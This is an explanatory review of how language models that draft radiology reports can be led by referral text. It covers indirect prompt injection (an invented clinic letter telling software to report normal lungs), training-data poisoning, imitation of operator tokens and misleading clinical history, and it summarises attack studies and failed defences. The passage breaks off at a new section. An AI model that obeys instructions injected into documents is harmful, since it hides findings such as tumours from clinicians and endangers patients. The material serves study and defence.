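# Prompt injection and hallucination when language models draft radiology reports from referral text

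## How outside text enters a drafted radiology report

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of an imaging examination, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, for the clinician who requested it. Hospitals now use language models to draft parts of these reports. The models work from images and text, and much of the text is written by people outside the radiology department, such as family doctors, staff at other hospitals and sometimes patients. This outside text can make a model follow an instruction that the hospital or company running it never gave, which is called prompt injection. The text can also contain errors, which the model may repeat. A model can also hallucinate, which means it writes a statement that none of its sources supports, even when nothing is wrong with its input.

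### From the request to the signed report

The following case is invented. A doctor at an outside clinic wants a chest CT for a patient with a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be cancer. In a letter attached to the request, the doctor writes that a 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe is growing, but gives no date for the earlier scan. The letter also contains an instruction for any software that processes it to report normal lungs. The hospital's records, however, show an unchanged 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe.

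The request identifies the patient, names the examination and gives clinical information. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, count as clinical information the current problem, past illnesses, medicines, allergies, the suspected diagnosis and the referrer's question. The indication is the short statement of why the clinic wants the scan. Referral text is all the free text the referrer sends with the request, including attached letters and earlier reports. In some hospitals, the request goes first to the radiographer, who performs the scan and passes on the images and request together. In others, a radiologist sees the request before the scan and chooses how it should be carried out.

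The scanner saves its images in DICOM, the standard file format for medical imaging. Each file has a header with defined fields for details such as the patient's identity, the date and the type of examination. The files go to the hospital's image archive, usually called PACS, and then to the reporting software, according to Physics World. There the radiologist views the images, reads the request and usually dictates the report. The report's two main parts are the findings, which describe what the images show, and the impression, which gives the conclusion.

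A drafting system adds a step before the dictation. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed one in live use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, between November 2023 and April 2024. When an X-ray was complete, a server collected the images and some clinical data from the health record and produced a draft, typically within three seconds. The draft appeared in a template in the usual reporting software, where the radiologist corrected and signed it. Radiologists finished their reports 15.5% faster with the drafts, and colleagues who reviewed a sample without knowing which reports had started from a draft found no difference in accuracy.

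The radiologists made a median of about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays, and about 63 for other X-rays. Some of these changes will have been stylistic, but this editing is the last check on outside text before it becomes part of the patient's record. The signed report then goes into the archive, where it can serve as an earlier report for the next examination.

### What the model receives

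Software converts text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, before a language model processes it. The model computes new tokens from these, and the software turns them back into words, as Nakaura, Ito and colleagues (2024) explain in *The impact of large language models on radiology*. Anything the model should take into account has to be in its input, so a drafting system joins several texts into one: the operator's instructions, which set the task and the form of the answer, then the referral text, any earlier reports and any findings already on record.

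*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) prints the instructions for one research system. They tell the model to act as an expert radiologist, write the findings for a chest X-ray, compare it with earlier studies and consider the available clinical context. So the operator wants the outside text to change the draft. Because a model that ignored the referral would do the job badly, a hospital cannot define safety as the absence of outside influence.

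A vision-language model takes images as well as text. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai built one. The company adapted a language model to radiology reports and separately trained an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers, on about six million pairs of images and reports. It then trained the combined system to answer questions about clinical cases. The finished model, which is not cleared for clinical use, accepts text and images mixed in a single input.

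Systems differ greatly in how much outside text they accept. The Northwestern model receives the current X-ray, one earlier study for comparison and five short items of text: the radiologist's name, the name of the procedure, the reason for the examination, the name of the earlier procedure and the time between the two. Only the reason for the examination is likely to be in the referrer's own words. The time between the procedures comes from the hospital's data, so the model does not have to infer it.

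Harrison.ai's draft reporting device analyses the current image alongside earlier images, the patient's clinical history and earlier reports, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The device is investigational, and the US regulator has not cleared it. In *MC-CXR*, a benchmark for chest X-ray models, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) warn that software increasingly attaches this kind of context automatically, and that the context may be out of date, belong to a different patient or come from a preliminary draft.

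### Four drafting tasks

The amount of outside text also depends on what the hospital asks the model to write.

The most modest use is to have the model condense the findings a radiologist dictates from the images into an impression, the report's conclusion. Radiologists report more than 100,000 examinations a day with software that drafts impressions this way, according to a Mosaic Clinical Technologies release, *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. *Chatbots in Radiology* points out that an impression has to combine the findings with clinical information, which is a good reason to give the model the indication too. But the input then contains two accounts of the patient, and they may disagree about something as basic as left and right. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* lists determining laterality (which side of the body a finding is on) among the known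 weaknesses of general-purpose language models.

Some systems draft the report from the images and the indication, before a radiologist has dictated any findings. If the referral is wrong, only the images and whatever else the hospital supplies can contradict it. Northwestern's system works this way, as do the vision-language models that Mosaic Clinical Technologies runs under a research protocol. Mosaic says its models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by October 22, 2026.

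Software can fill a report template from recorded findings without using referral text. AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* describes a system for bone density scans in which software reads the measurements off the images and fixed rules turn them into a complete draft. At two academic sites, the median time from scan to final signature fell from 2.40 to 0.96 hours. For CT, a2z Radiology AI sells software in the European Union that checks a scan for 182 findings and sends a list to the hospital's reporting system, which can prepare draft text from it. Outside text still enters the draft if the template has a line for clinical history and the software copies that line from the request.

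Summarising history is at the other extreme, since nearly everything the model condenses comes from elsewhere. Radiologists have reason to want such summaries, because incomplete referrals often leave them to piece together the clinical background from several unstructured notes (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*). *Application of artificial intelligence in paediatric oncology imaging* cites work in which radiologists overwhelmingly preferred histories written by a language model to the standard request.

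| Task | Input from the department | Input from outside | Who can write the outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression from dictated findings | The radiologist's dictation | Indication; sometimes an earlier report | The referring clinician; radiologists elsewhere |
| Draft from images plus indication | New images and their headers; the department's earlier reports | Indication; attached letters; outside reports and images | The referring clinic; other hospitals |
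| Template from recorded findings | Measurements and findings in fixed fields | None needed; a history line if the template copies one | The referring clinician |
| Summary of history | The department's earlier reports | Letters; clinic notes; outside reports; patient questionnaires | Outside clinics; anyone who adds notes to the health record; patients |

The table includes patients because some departments ask them for information. In one study in the review by Castillo and colleagues, patients about to have an abdominal CT filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and past operations. With their answers, one radiologist identified the cause of pain in seven more cases and another in four more. All the people in the last column can put words into the drafting system's input without having access to the system.

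The output of one task can also become the input to another. A hospital may give a model-written summary of the history to a second model that drafts from the images, and a false claim from the clinic's letter then appears to come from an internal document. The same thing happens more slowly when a radiologist signs a report that repeats the claim and that report is used for a later examination.

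### Why the hospital cannot simply withhold the referral

Withholding the referral text from the model would keep out the sentence in the clinic's letter, but it would also discard information that makes human readers more accurate. Of the 20 studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, typically by having the same radiologists read the same images twice with different amounts of clinical information. Most found that accuracy improved with more information. In one study of limb injuries, it rose from 72% to 80% when the readers knew exactly where the symptoms were.

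Clinical questions also affect what a report covers. When a request for a child's abdominal X-ray asked about the position of a feeding tube, 134 of 141 reports gave it, compared with 4 of 13 when the request left the question out. A model without the indication would face the same difficulty, since its input would not include the question the report has to answer.

The study closest to the invented chest CT is *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, by Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022). Three radiologists read the CT scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. They read the scans first with no history and then, at least three months later, with the clinical information from the request, from which the team had removed any suspected diagnosis. Accuracy in detecting the primary tumour rose from 77% to 87%. The least experienced reader improved most,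 from 70% to 86%. For lung cancer, accuracy rose from 63% to 89%, though the numbers were small and the result was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. There was no benefit for liver cancer.

The general size of the benefit is unclear. Two of the 16 accuracy studies found none. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment with plain X-rays in which accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, and *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites a study of abdominal CT in which missing clinical information did not reduce accuracy. The studies in the review are of middling quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9, and the oldest dates from 1963. Most of the evidence still points to a benefit, and its size seems to depend on the examination and on how specific the information is.

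Wrong information in a referral can cause errors, and it misled radiologists long before language models drafted reports. In one small experiment from the review, radiologists detected 84% of subtle abnormalities on chest X-rays when the history hinted at them and 38% when it did not. But all nine false alarms were for abnormalities that the history had suggested. Another study in the review compared CT reports written before and after the radiologists saw the request. Most of the changes were improvements, but in three of the five cases where the request was incorrect, the report became less accurate.

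Faulty requests are common. In a study of 315 CT and MRI examinations, also in the review, 43% were judged to have an incomplete or inaccurate indication that could have affected the interpretation. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 72% of the radiologists who responded were dissatisfied with the history on referral forms.

The evidence above concerns human readers. For drafting models, Huang and colleagues report that tests with altered inputs confirmed that the clinical text given to their model was useful, as judged by automated measures of report quality. They tested only one model at one institution, with very short clinical text. But the result agrees with the evidence from human readers, so a hospital that wants useful drafts will probably have to give the model at least the indication.

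### Three possible failures in the chest CT

Suppose the hospital gives the clinic's letter to a model that drafts from the images.

The model may follow the sentence addressed to software and report normal lungs. This would be indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction arrives inside a document, from someone who never uses the model. The draft would then omit the 8 mm nodule. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that appears in the sources but not in the draft.

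The model may instead ignore that sentence and copy the false history, so that the draft describes a growing 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. This history is an example of misleading context, which is false, outdated or irrelevant information that contains no instruction. The draft would have the wrong side, size and trend, and a reader might send the patient for tests because of it. It would still be faithful to the letter, meaning that it agrees with a source the model received, so comparing the draft with the letter alone would not reveal the error.

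Third, the model may invent a date for the comparison scan. Reports on nodules routinely identify the earlier scan used for comparison and give its date, but the letter mentions an earlier scan without a date. If nothing else in the input supplies one, any date in the draft is a hallucination. The draft could still have the correct lobe and size. A radiologist looking at the new images would have a fair chance of noticing a missing nodule or one on the wrong side, but someone would have to look up the earlier scan in the archive to catch an invented date.

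## When referral text acts as an instruction

A language model may follow the instruction addressed to software in the clinic's letter, whereas a radiologist would be puzzled by it and carry on reading.

### What counts as prompt injection

Prompt injection makes a model follow an instruction that its operator (the hospital or company running the system) did not give. An injection is direct when the person using the model enters it, and indirect when it arrives in a document from someone else. In referral text it is nearly always indirect, because the referrer sends a document and does not use the model.

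Jailbreaking also uses text to get unwanted output from a model, but the user is the one trying to get past the model's safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* treats jailbreaking as related to prompt injection but distinct from it. A radiologist who opens a draft affected by an injection is not trying to break the system and is one of the people the attack deceives.

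Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. The attacker puts harmful examples into the data used to train or adapt it, and the model then misbehaves even when its input is clean. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned GPT-4o using 1,000 patient notes. After training on harmful answers, the model recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 20% of test patients, compared with 99.5% after training on clean answers. The poisoned model's scores on three sets of medical exam and research questions fell by less than four percentage points, so routine testing would probably not have revealed the change. A hospital can remove an injection by deleting the letter, but it would have to replace or retrain a poisoned model.

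The letter's false history of a growing nodule is misleading context, not an injection, because it contains no instructions for the model.

### One sequence of tokens

Referral text can act as an instruction because the model receives it and the operator's instructions as a single sequence of tokens. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the draft is complete. The operator's instruction to write a findings section affects the draft only by shifting these probabilities, and a sentence in the clinic's letter shifts them in the same way.

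Developers train models on many examples that pair an instruction with a response carrying it out. The models learn a general tendency to carry out instructions, including those outside the operator's text. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

Most systems label the parts of the input with special tokens that show where the operator's text ends and other text begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But these labels are tokens in the same sequence, and an attacker may be able to imitate them. Hauke and colleagues imitated them in 50 hospital discharge summaries, so that the injected text appeared to come from the operator, and then asked the model Gemma-3 to recommend a treatment for high blood pressure. It recommended the drug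 named in the injected text in all 50 cases, and in none when the summaries came without the injected text.

Database programmers dealt with a similar problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs a patient's name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) concludes that ordinary tampering with stored data can therefore become prompt injection once software puts the data into a prompt.

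An operator can add a sentence telling the model to ignore any instructions in the referral. This may make the model less likely to follow them, but it does not prevent it from doing so, because the added sentence is just more text in the same sequence. Only testing can show how much it helps.

### An honest request from a referrer

A referrer may write "please report as urgent". This is an instruction from outside the department that the operator did not write, but it is also a normal request for a doctor to make. Whether it counts as prompt injection depends on what the operator has told the system to do with such requests.

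The operator's instructions may provide for urgency, for example by having the model copy the request into a priority field. A model that does so is following the operator, and there is no injection. If the operator's instructions do not mention urgency and the model changes the draft anyway, the change counts as injection even if the referrer was honest and meant no harm, because the definition depends on who has the authority to instruct the model.

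The word "urgent" in a referral can have quite different effects. It could move the examination up the radiologist's list, as the referrer wants, or add "urgent" to the draft's heading, which does no harm. It could also make the model describe an old rib fracture as new, because urgent requests and acute findings tend to occur together in the reports it was trained on. The request would then have changed the account of what the images show, which no referrer is entitled to do.

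As a working rule, a hospital can let referral text determine which questions the report answers and how soon, but not what the answers are. When a referrer asks where a child's feeding tube lies, the draft should give its position. The request in the clinic's letter for a report of normal lungs, whatever the scan shows, breaks this rule.

Some honest requests are harder to classify. A referrer might write that there is no need to comment on a known nodule, meaning only to save the radiologist time. A model that complied would leave the nodule out of the report even if it had doubled in size. A filter that looks for hostile language would miss this request, and one strict enough to remove every request would also remove the question about the feeding tube. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which requests the model may act on.

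### Routes and motives

Any text that reaches the model can carry an injection. The simplest route is the indication or a typed letter. Scanned attachments can also carry one, because text-recognition software converts them to text before the model receives them. Image headers can too, because some of their fields hold free text that a technician or another hospital's software filled in. Earlier reports are another route, including those the hospital itself signed after a radiologist missed the injected text.

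A vision-language model can also read text inside an image, such as a label next to the anatomy. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that an attacker can hide instructions in images, metadata or characters that do not show on the screen. A radiologist who reads the letter carefully may therefore never see the instructions the model received.

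An attacker can add instructions to a document that someone else wrote. Images made elsewhere often arrive on a disc or through a shared server, and many hospitals send data to an outside company that runs the model. Clusmann and colleagues say that someone could add text during either transfer, for example with a malicious browser extension. Hospital systems exchange requests and results as messages in a standard format, HL7. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a tool that researchers built in 2018 that could read and change these messages in transit, because the format lacked security features. In 2019, another team altered DICOM files so that signs of lung cancer appeared or disappeared. Someone with that much access could do damage without a language model, but adding a sentence takes far less skill than faking a tumour in a scan.

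Clusmann and colleagues list criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers. Yang and colleagues add companies and care providers that could profit if a model recommended more scans or a particular drug.

People might also inject instructions into referral text for more ordinary reasons. A clinic might want its patients seen sooner. A doctor who overlooked a nodule last year might want the new report to omit it. Patients who fill in questionnaires or bring their own documents may need a clean report for an employer or insurer, or a positive one for a compensation claim. These motives are conjecture, and the four main studies of injection in medicine are all simulations.

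### Making a model miss a tumour

Of the four experiments, the one by Clusmann and colleagues most closely resembles the sentence in the clinic's letter, because its injected text was meant to make a model overlook a visible lesion. The team used single images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. Nine showed the liver on CT, MRI or ultrasound, and the rest were skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. The team asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short template, with and without injected text that called for a healthy result. This text appeared in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it. The team made 594 attacks on four models in the summer of 2024, and a doctor judged whether each answer reported the lesion.

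| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the outcome researchers define as success. Clusmann and colleagues calculate theirs by subtracting the model's miss rate without the attack from its miss rate with it, which excludes lesions the model would have missed anyway. The rate ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, it was 58% for CT, 49% for MRI and 32% for ultrasound.

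Injected text worked in most models when it was in the written prompt or the image itself, but did less harm when it was in the preceding image. Faint lettering, which a person would probably overlook, worked about as well as clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of lesions with faint text, fewer than with no injection at all, which illustrates how unstable percentages are with 18 images.

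The tumour was in the image, but injected text still led the models to omit it from their answers, so a hospital cannot assume that the images will correct a bad referral. The study is a much weaker guide to how often this would happen in practice. The models received one slice of a CT scan, while a radiologist reads hundreds. They were general-purpose chatbots with high miss rates even without injected text, and they wrote short descriptions rather than reports. Every patient had cancer, so the study could not measure whether injected text can also make a model report a tumour that is not there.

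### Instructions in the operator's prompt and in the user's message

The position of injected text in the input may affect how readily a model follows it. Yang and colleagues tested the position most favourable to an attacker, the operator's own prompt. In a study that also covered model poisoning, they gave several models summaries of 200 real hospital notes and asked whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to give and which tests to order. They left the notes clean and put the malicious text in the hidden prompt that the system adds around each note, as a dishonest supplier of the system could.

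Under the attack, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 6% of patients, down from 88%. It suggested a dangerous combination of drugs for 61%, up from 1%, and an MRI scan for 94%, up from 30%. The results for GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 70B were similar. PMC-Llama 13B, which its developers had adapted to medical text, changed much less, suggesting the dangerous combination for 11% of patients, up from 2.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's generally poor understanding of instructions, which the attack relies on.

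These figures are probably close to the worst case for referral text, since developers train models to follow the operator's prompt above everything else. They don't measure how a model responds to an instruction inside a patient note, because none of the notes contained one.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) altered the user's message instead. They simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 situations, such as a headache or nausea in pregnancy. In half of the conversations, software added an instruction to the patient's third message. Some instructions built on what the patient had already said. Others included invented research or guidelines that favoured a dangerous drug. An attack succeeded if the model's next main recommendation was unsafe.

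The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while 4 of the 108 conversations without an injection also produced unsafe advice. It succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. In 75 of the 108, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. The paper's breakdown by level of harm is hard to use because it lists five situations as extremely harmful, which should give 45 conversations, but reports results for 36.

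The first three models were small and cheap, so in October 2025 the team also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were then among the most capable available. This time the injected text was in the patient's first message, as if malicious code in the browser had altered the message before it reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models did so without the injection. These fifteen runs of one scenario show that the attack could work on strong models, but they do not give a reliable success rate.

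The study is limited as evidence about radiology because a chatbot treats its user's message as a request to answer, whereas a drafting system receives the referral as background material. The invented research also combines a false claim with an instruction, and the study cannot separate their effects.

### Injected documents, and the difference between success and harm

A successful attack may do no harm. For example, injected text could make a draft end with an advertisement for the clinic, which would leave the patient no worse off. But an attack that makes the draft omit a single nodule could delay treatment for cancer. A success rate that counts both attacks equally is a poor measure of the risk to patients.

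*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem, with 9,697 items derived from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Most are harmless or borderline questions for comparison, but 1,226 are attacks. In the 644 direct attacks, the injected text is in the user's question. In the other 582, it is in a document supplied with the question, such as a forged guideline update. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, grades each answer for harm from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). Grade 2 means that the answer could mislead someone, and grade 3 that it could cause serious harm.

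The benchmark reports two rates from the same grades:

- attack success rate = answers graded 2 or higher ÷ all attacks
- clinical harm event rate = answers graded 3 or higher ÷ all attacks

The difference between them is the share of answers graded exactly 2. An attack counts as successful here if the answer was at least moderately harmful, whether or not the model followed the instruction in the text. So the MPIB figures are not comparable with the miss rates for cancer images or the unsafe recommendations in the chatbot study.

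Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 models. The table gives the results for five of them with no added defences.

| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: clinical harm | Document: attack success | Document: clinical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
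| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

The rates of success and serious harm are close for direct attacks but differ more for attacks through documents. More than half of the document attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded, while about one in 13 led to serious harm. The last three models in the table have had extra medical training, which gave them no consistent advantage.

The lower harm rate for document attacks may reflect the questions rather than the position of the hostile text. The direct attacks all concern medication or emergencies, where almost any wrong answer is dangerous, while the document attacks all concern general health information or the evidence for a treatment. The design therefore does not support the conclusion that hostile text is safer in a document than in the user's message. Some of the forged documents also contain no instruction, only a wrong dose or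 an outdated claim, so this report would count them as misleading context.

The absolute figures need even more caution. Each rate is based on 67 direct or 64 document attacks per model. Across all the attack tests, the grading model's verdict was unreadable in 27% of cases, and the team counted each of those as the worst outcome. In a sensitivity analysis without this rule, MedGemma-27B's harm rate for document attacks fell from 26.6% to 3.1%, though Qwen-2.5-72B's stayed at 7.8%. The rates also depend on the grader. In one comparison of direct attacks, Llama-3.1-70B's harm rate was 72% with the main grader, 21% with a smaller Qwen model and zero with a third model. Two doctors who graded 300 answers agreed well with each other on which were seriously harmful, but this did not establish whether the automatic grades were right.

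In July 2026 the team added a small check of newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no seriously harmful answers to the document attacks, although attack success was still 41% and 55%, respectively. The grader classed about 80% of their answers as refusals. Refusing may be the best response to a question about a forged guideline, but it would leave a radiologist without a draft report.

The distinction between the two rates holds despite these doubts. A hospital that measures only whether injected text changed the draft will not know whether the change would have mattered to a patient.

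### What happened when researchers tried to stop the attacks

The simplest countermeasure is to add a sentence to the operator's prompt. Clusmann and colleagues reminded the models of their ethical duties as medical systems, which lowered the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. The team also had a second copy of the model check the image for malicious content and correct the first answer if necessary. That did not reliably help either, alone or with the reminder. This is not very surprising, since the second copy received the same image and was open to the same injection.

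Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the prompts before the models received them. Attack success fell by an average of 33% for GPT-4o but only 6% for Llama-3.3 70B. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could tell manipulated answers from clean ones, and its accuracy was below 1%. The manipulated answers included plausible medical reasons, such as a claim that a vaccine might worsen a condition the patient already had.

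MPIB compares four defences with an unprotected model:

- a stronger operator prompt, which gives the operator's instructions priority over any document
- an input guard, in which a small language model rewrites the user's question to remove hostile instructions
- a context sanitiser, in which a small language model does the same to the documents
- a combination of the input guard and the context sanitiser

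The input guard was often the most useful defence against direct attacks. It lowered the clinical harm event rate from 65.7% to 50.7% for Qwen-2.5-72B, but no defence brought any model below 50.7%. The sanitiser is the most relevant defence for a drafting system, because referral text arrives as a document. It lowered the harm rate from document attacks for eight of the 13 models, left it unchanged for three and raised it for two. For MMed-Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 64.1% to 75.0%.

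Defences can also cause harm. In 14 cases, Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe answer without protection but a harmful one after the input guard rewrote the question, removing the clinical details and leaving the injected text. The combined defence raised the share of harmless questions that Meditron-70B wrongly refused, from 16% to 34%. Lee, Jang and Choi describe these defences as diagnostic tools and warn against using them as protection in a clinic.

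### The experiment that is missing

Searches of preprints and PubMed up to November 2026 found no experiment that tested how an injected instruction in referral text affects the radiology report a model drafts from it. The searches were not exhaustive, and companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

In the closest study, Hauke and colleagues also hid instructions in the 50 discharge summaries to make a model leave out diagnoses when it summarised them. The resulting summaries were fluent and reassuring, and two doctors who read a sample without seeing the originals flagged almost none as suspicious. A discharge summary resembles an attached letter, and summarising a patient's history is one of the four drafting tasks, so this result applies fairly directly to radiology. But the model had no images to work from, and the doctors had nothing to compare the summaries with, whereas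 a radiologist has the scan and usually the letter.

Other studies cover only part of this problem. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates generated radiology reports after planting altered reports in the collection from which a system retrieves examples. The altered reports contain false findings, such as a mildly enlarged heart in a normal patient, but no instructions. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests injected notes on groups of cooperating medical models, but scores their answers to exam questions rather than radiology reports. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) changes terms in the impressions of real CT and MRI reports, also without adding instructions.

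These studies make it likely that some drafting systems would follow an instruction in a referral. Models have followed injected text in a patient's message, a discharge summary and a medical image, and a drafting system receives the same kinds of input through the same mechanism. The studies don't establish how often this would happen. They also don't show how well current models resist, because newer versions have replaced all the models in the four main studies. Newer models are not necessarily safer, since Yang and colleagues found Llama-3.3 70B easier to manipulate than the older Llama-2 models.

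The type of system may matter more than the age of the model. A vision-language model built on a general-purpose language model inherits that model's tendency to follow instructions. A narrower model trained only to turn an X-ray and a few short fields into a report might behave more like PMC-Llama and be little affected by an instruction in the indication, but it could still repeat a false history from the same field.

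## False or irrelevant clinical history

A model that ignores the instruction in the clinic's letter can still write a wrong report, because the letter also wrongly describes a growing 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. The patient's nodule is in the right upper lobe, measures 8 mm and has not changed.

### Faithful to the letter but wrong about the patient

The letter's false history is misleading context. A filter that removed every instruction from the letter would leave the words "left" and "growing" in place, because neither is an instruction. A model that repeats them is not hallucinating, since both claims come from the letter. These errors about the patient can be found only by checking the draft against a better source, here the images or the hospital's own records.

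The new CT shows which lung the nodule is in, so a model that reads images well can reject "left". A single scan can't show whether the nodule is "growing", because growth is a change between two dates. If the hospital gives the model only the new scan and the letter, even a model that read images perfectly could only attribute the claim of growth to the letter or leave it out.

True statements can also mislead if they are outdated or irrelevant. A report of pneumonia from last winter was correct when a radiologist signed it, but it is a poor guide to this week's chest X-ray. A normal knee X-ray is irrelevant to the lungs.

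### Counting changed answers

The most detailed measurements come from MC-CXR, the benchmark in which Lee and colleagues showed ten vision-language models the same chest X-rays with and without misleading context. Its 240 cases cover 233 patients in MIMIC-CXR, a public database of chest X-rays and their reports. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible but false one that did not appear in the patient's report.

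The team then prepared a reliable and a misleading version of five kinds of context:

- the indication
- an earlier report
- a preliminary note, which is a short provisional reading of the current X-ray
- an earlier X-ray, either the patient's own or one from another patient with the false finding
- an arrow on the current X-ray, pointing either at the finding or away from it

For the misleading texts, the radiologist rewrote part of the original to imply the false finding and kept the rest. Including the X-ray alone, there were 11 conditions. They produced 2,522 test items rather than 2,640 because the arrows did not suit every case. For each item, the model had to choose one of 12 answers, such as pneumonia, fracture or no finding, and reply with a single letter.

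The benchmark uses two measures:

- switch-to-wrong rate = cases the model got right from the X-ray alone but wrong with the context ÷ all cases it got right from the X-ray alone
- context-aligned error rate = switched cases in which the model chose the false finding ÷ all switched cases

Suppose a model interprets 40 of 100 X-rays correctly. With a misleading earlier report attached, it gets 24 of those 40 wrong. Its switch-to-wrong rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. If 18 of the 24 wrong answers name the finding that the report implied, the context-aligned error rate is 18 ÷ 24, or 75%. Both rates exclude the 60 X-rays that the model misread without the report, because the report cannot have caused those errors.

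The second rate helps distinguish a model that follows the text from one that simply makes more errors when given extra input. A model that chose its wrong answers at random would choose the false finding in about 1 of every 11 errors.

| Context | Right answers that changed, reliable version | Right answers that changed, misleading version | Changed answers that matched the false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
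| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading images often led models to abandon a correct answer, but misleading text had more influence on which wrong answer they gave instead. When Lee and colleagues pooled all the errors, 74.6% of those that followed misleading text matched the false finding, compared with 17.6% of those that followed misleading images. The difference went the same way in each of the ten models.

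The column for reliable context is the baseline for the others. Real indications also turned 31.3% of right answers into wrong ones, so misleading indications added only about 14 percentage points. Misleading earlier reports added about 33 points and misleading preliminary notes about 65. The indication is the text drafting systems most commonly receive, and on these figures it is the least dangerous of the three.

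Preliminary notes are the most harmful, but they are also the least typical of referral text, because they are presented as descriptions of the current X-ray. The closest equivalent in a referral would be another hospital's provisional reading, sent with the images.

### How far to trust these rates

The models were poor at reading X-rays. Their accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, got 20 of 240 right, exactly the 8.3% that guessing among 12 options would give. A lucky guess is easily lost when anything in the input changes, which probably explains some of the switching with reliable context. Lucky guesses do not explain the gap between text and images, which was about the same when the team left out models with less than 20% accuracy.

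That gap may also have arisen because the models could not detect the false finding in the other patients' X-rays. The radiologist chose those X-rays to show the finding, but the team did not check whether the models could detect it. If a model can't detect pneumonia in an X-ray, that X-ray won't mislead it into reporting pneumonia.

The benchmark also requires a single answer from A to L. A written report can include a disagreement between the referral letter and the image, but here a model can respond correctly only by picking the correct finding. One radiologist selected and wrote nearly all of the material. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and judged the correct finding valid in 43 and the false one plausible in 31, with most of the rest unclear rather than wrong. Each model answered each item only once, so there is no measure of how much the rates would vary between runs.

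The benchmark doesn't test the errors in the clinic's letter, which gives the wrong side, size and trend. When the radiologist rewrote the texts, they deliberately kept the side of the body and any wording about change over time, and none of the 12 answers includes a measurement. We therefore still don't know how often a model copies a wrong "left", a wrong size or an unfounded "growing".

### Swapping the text between patients

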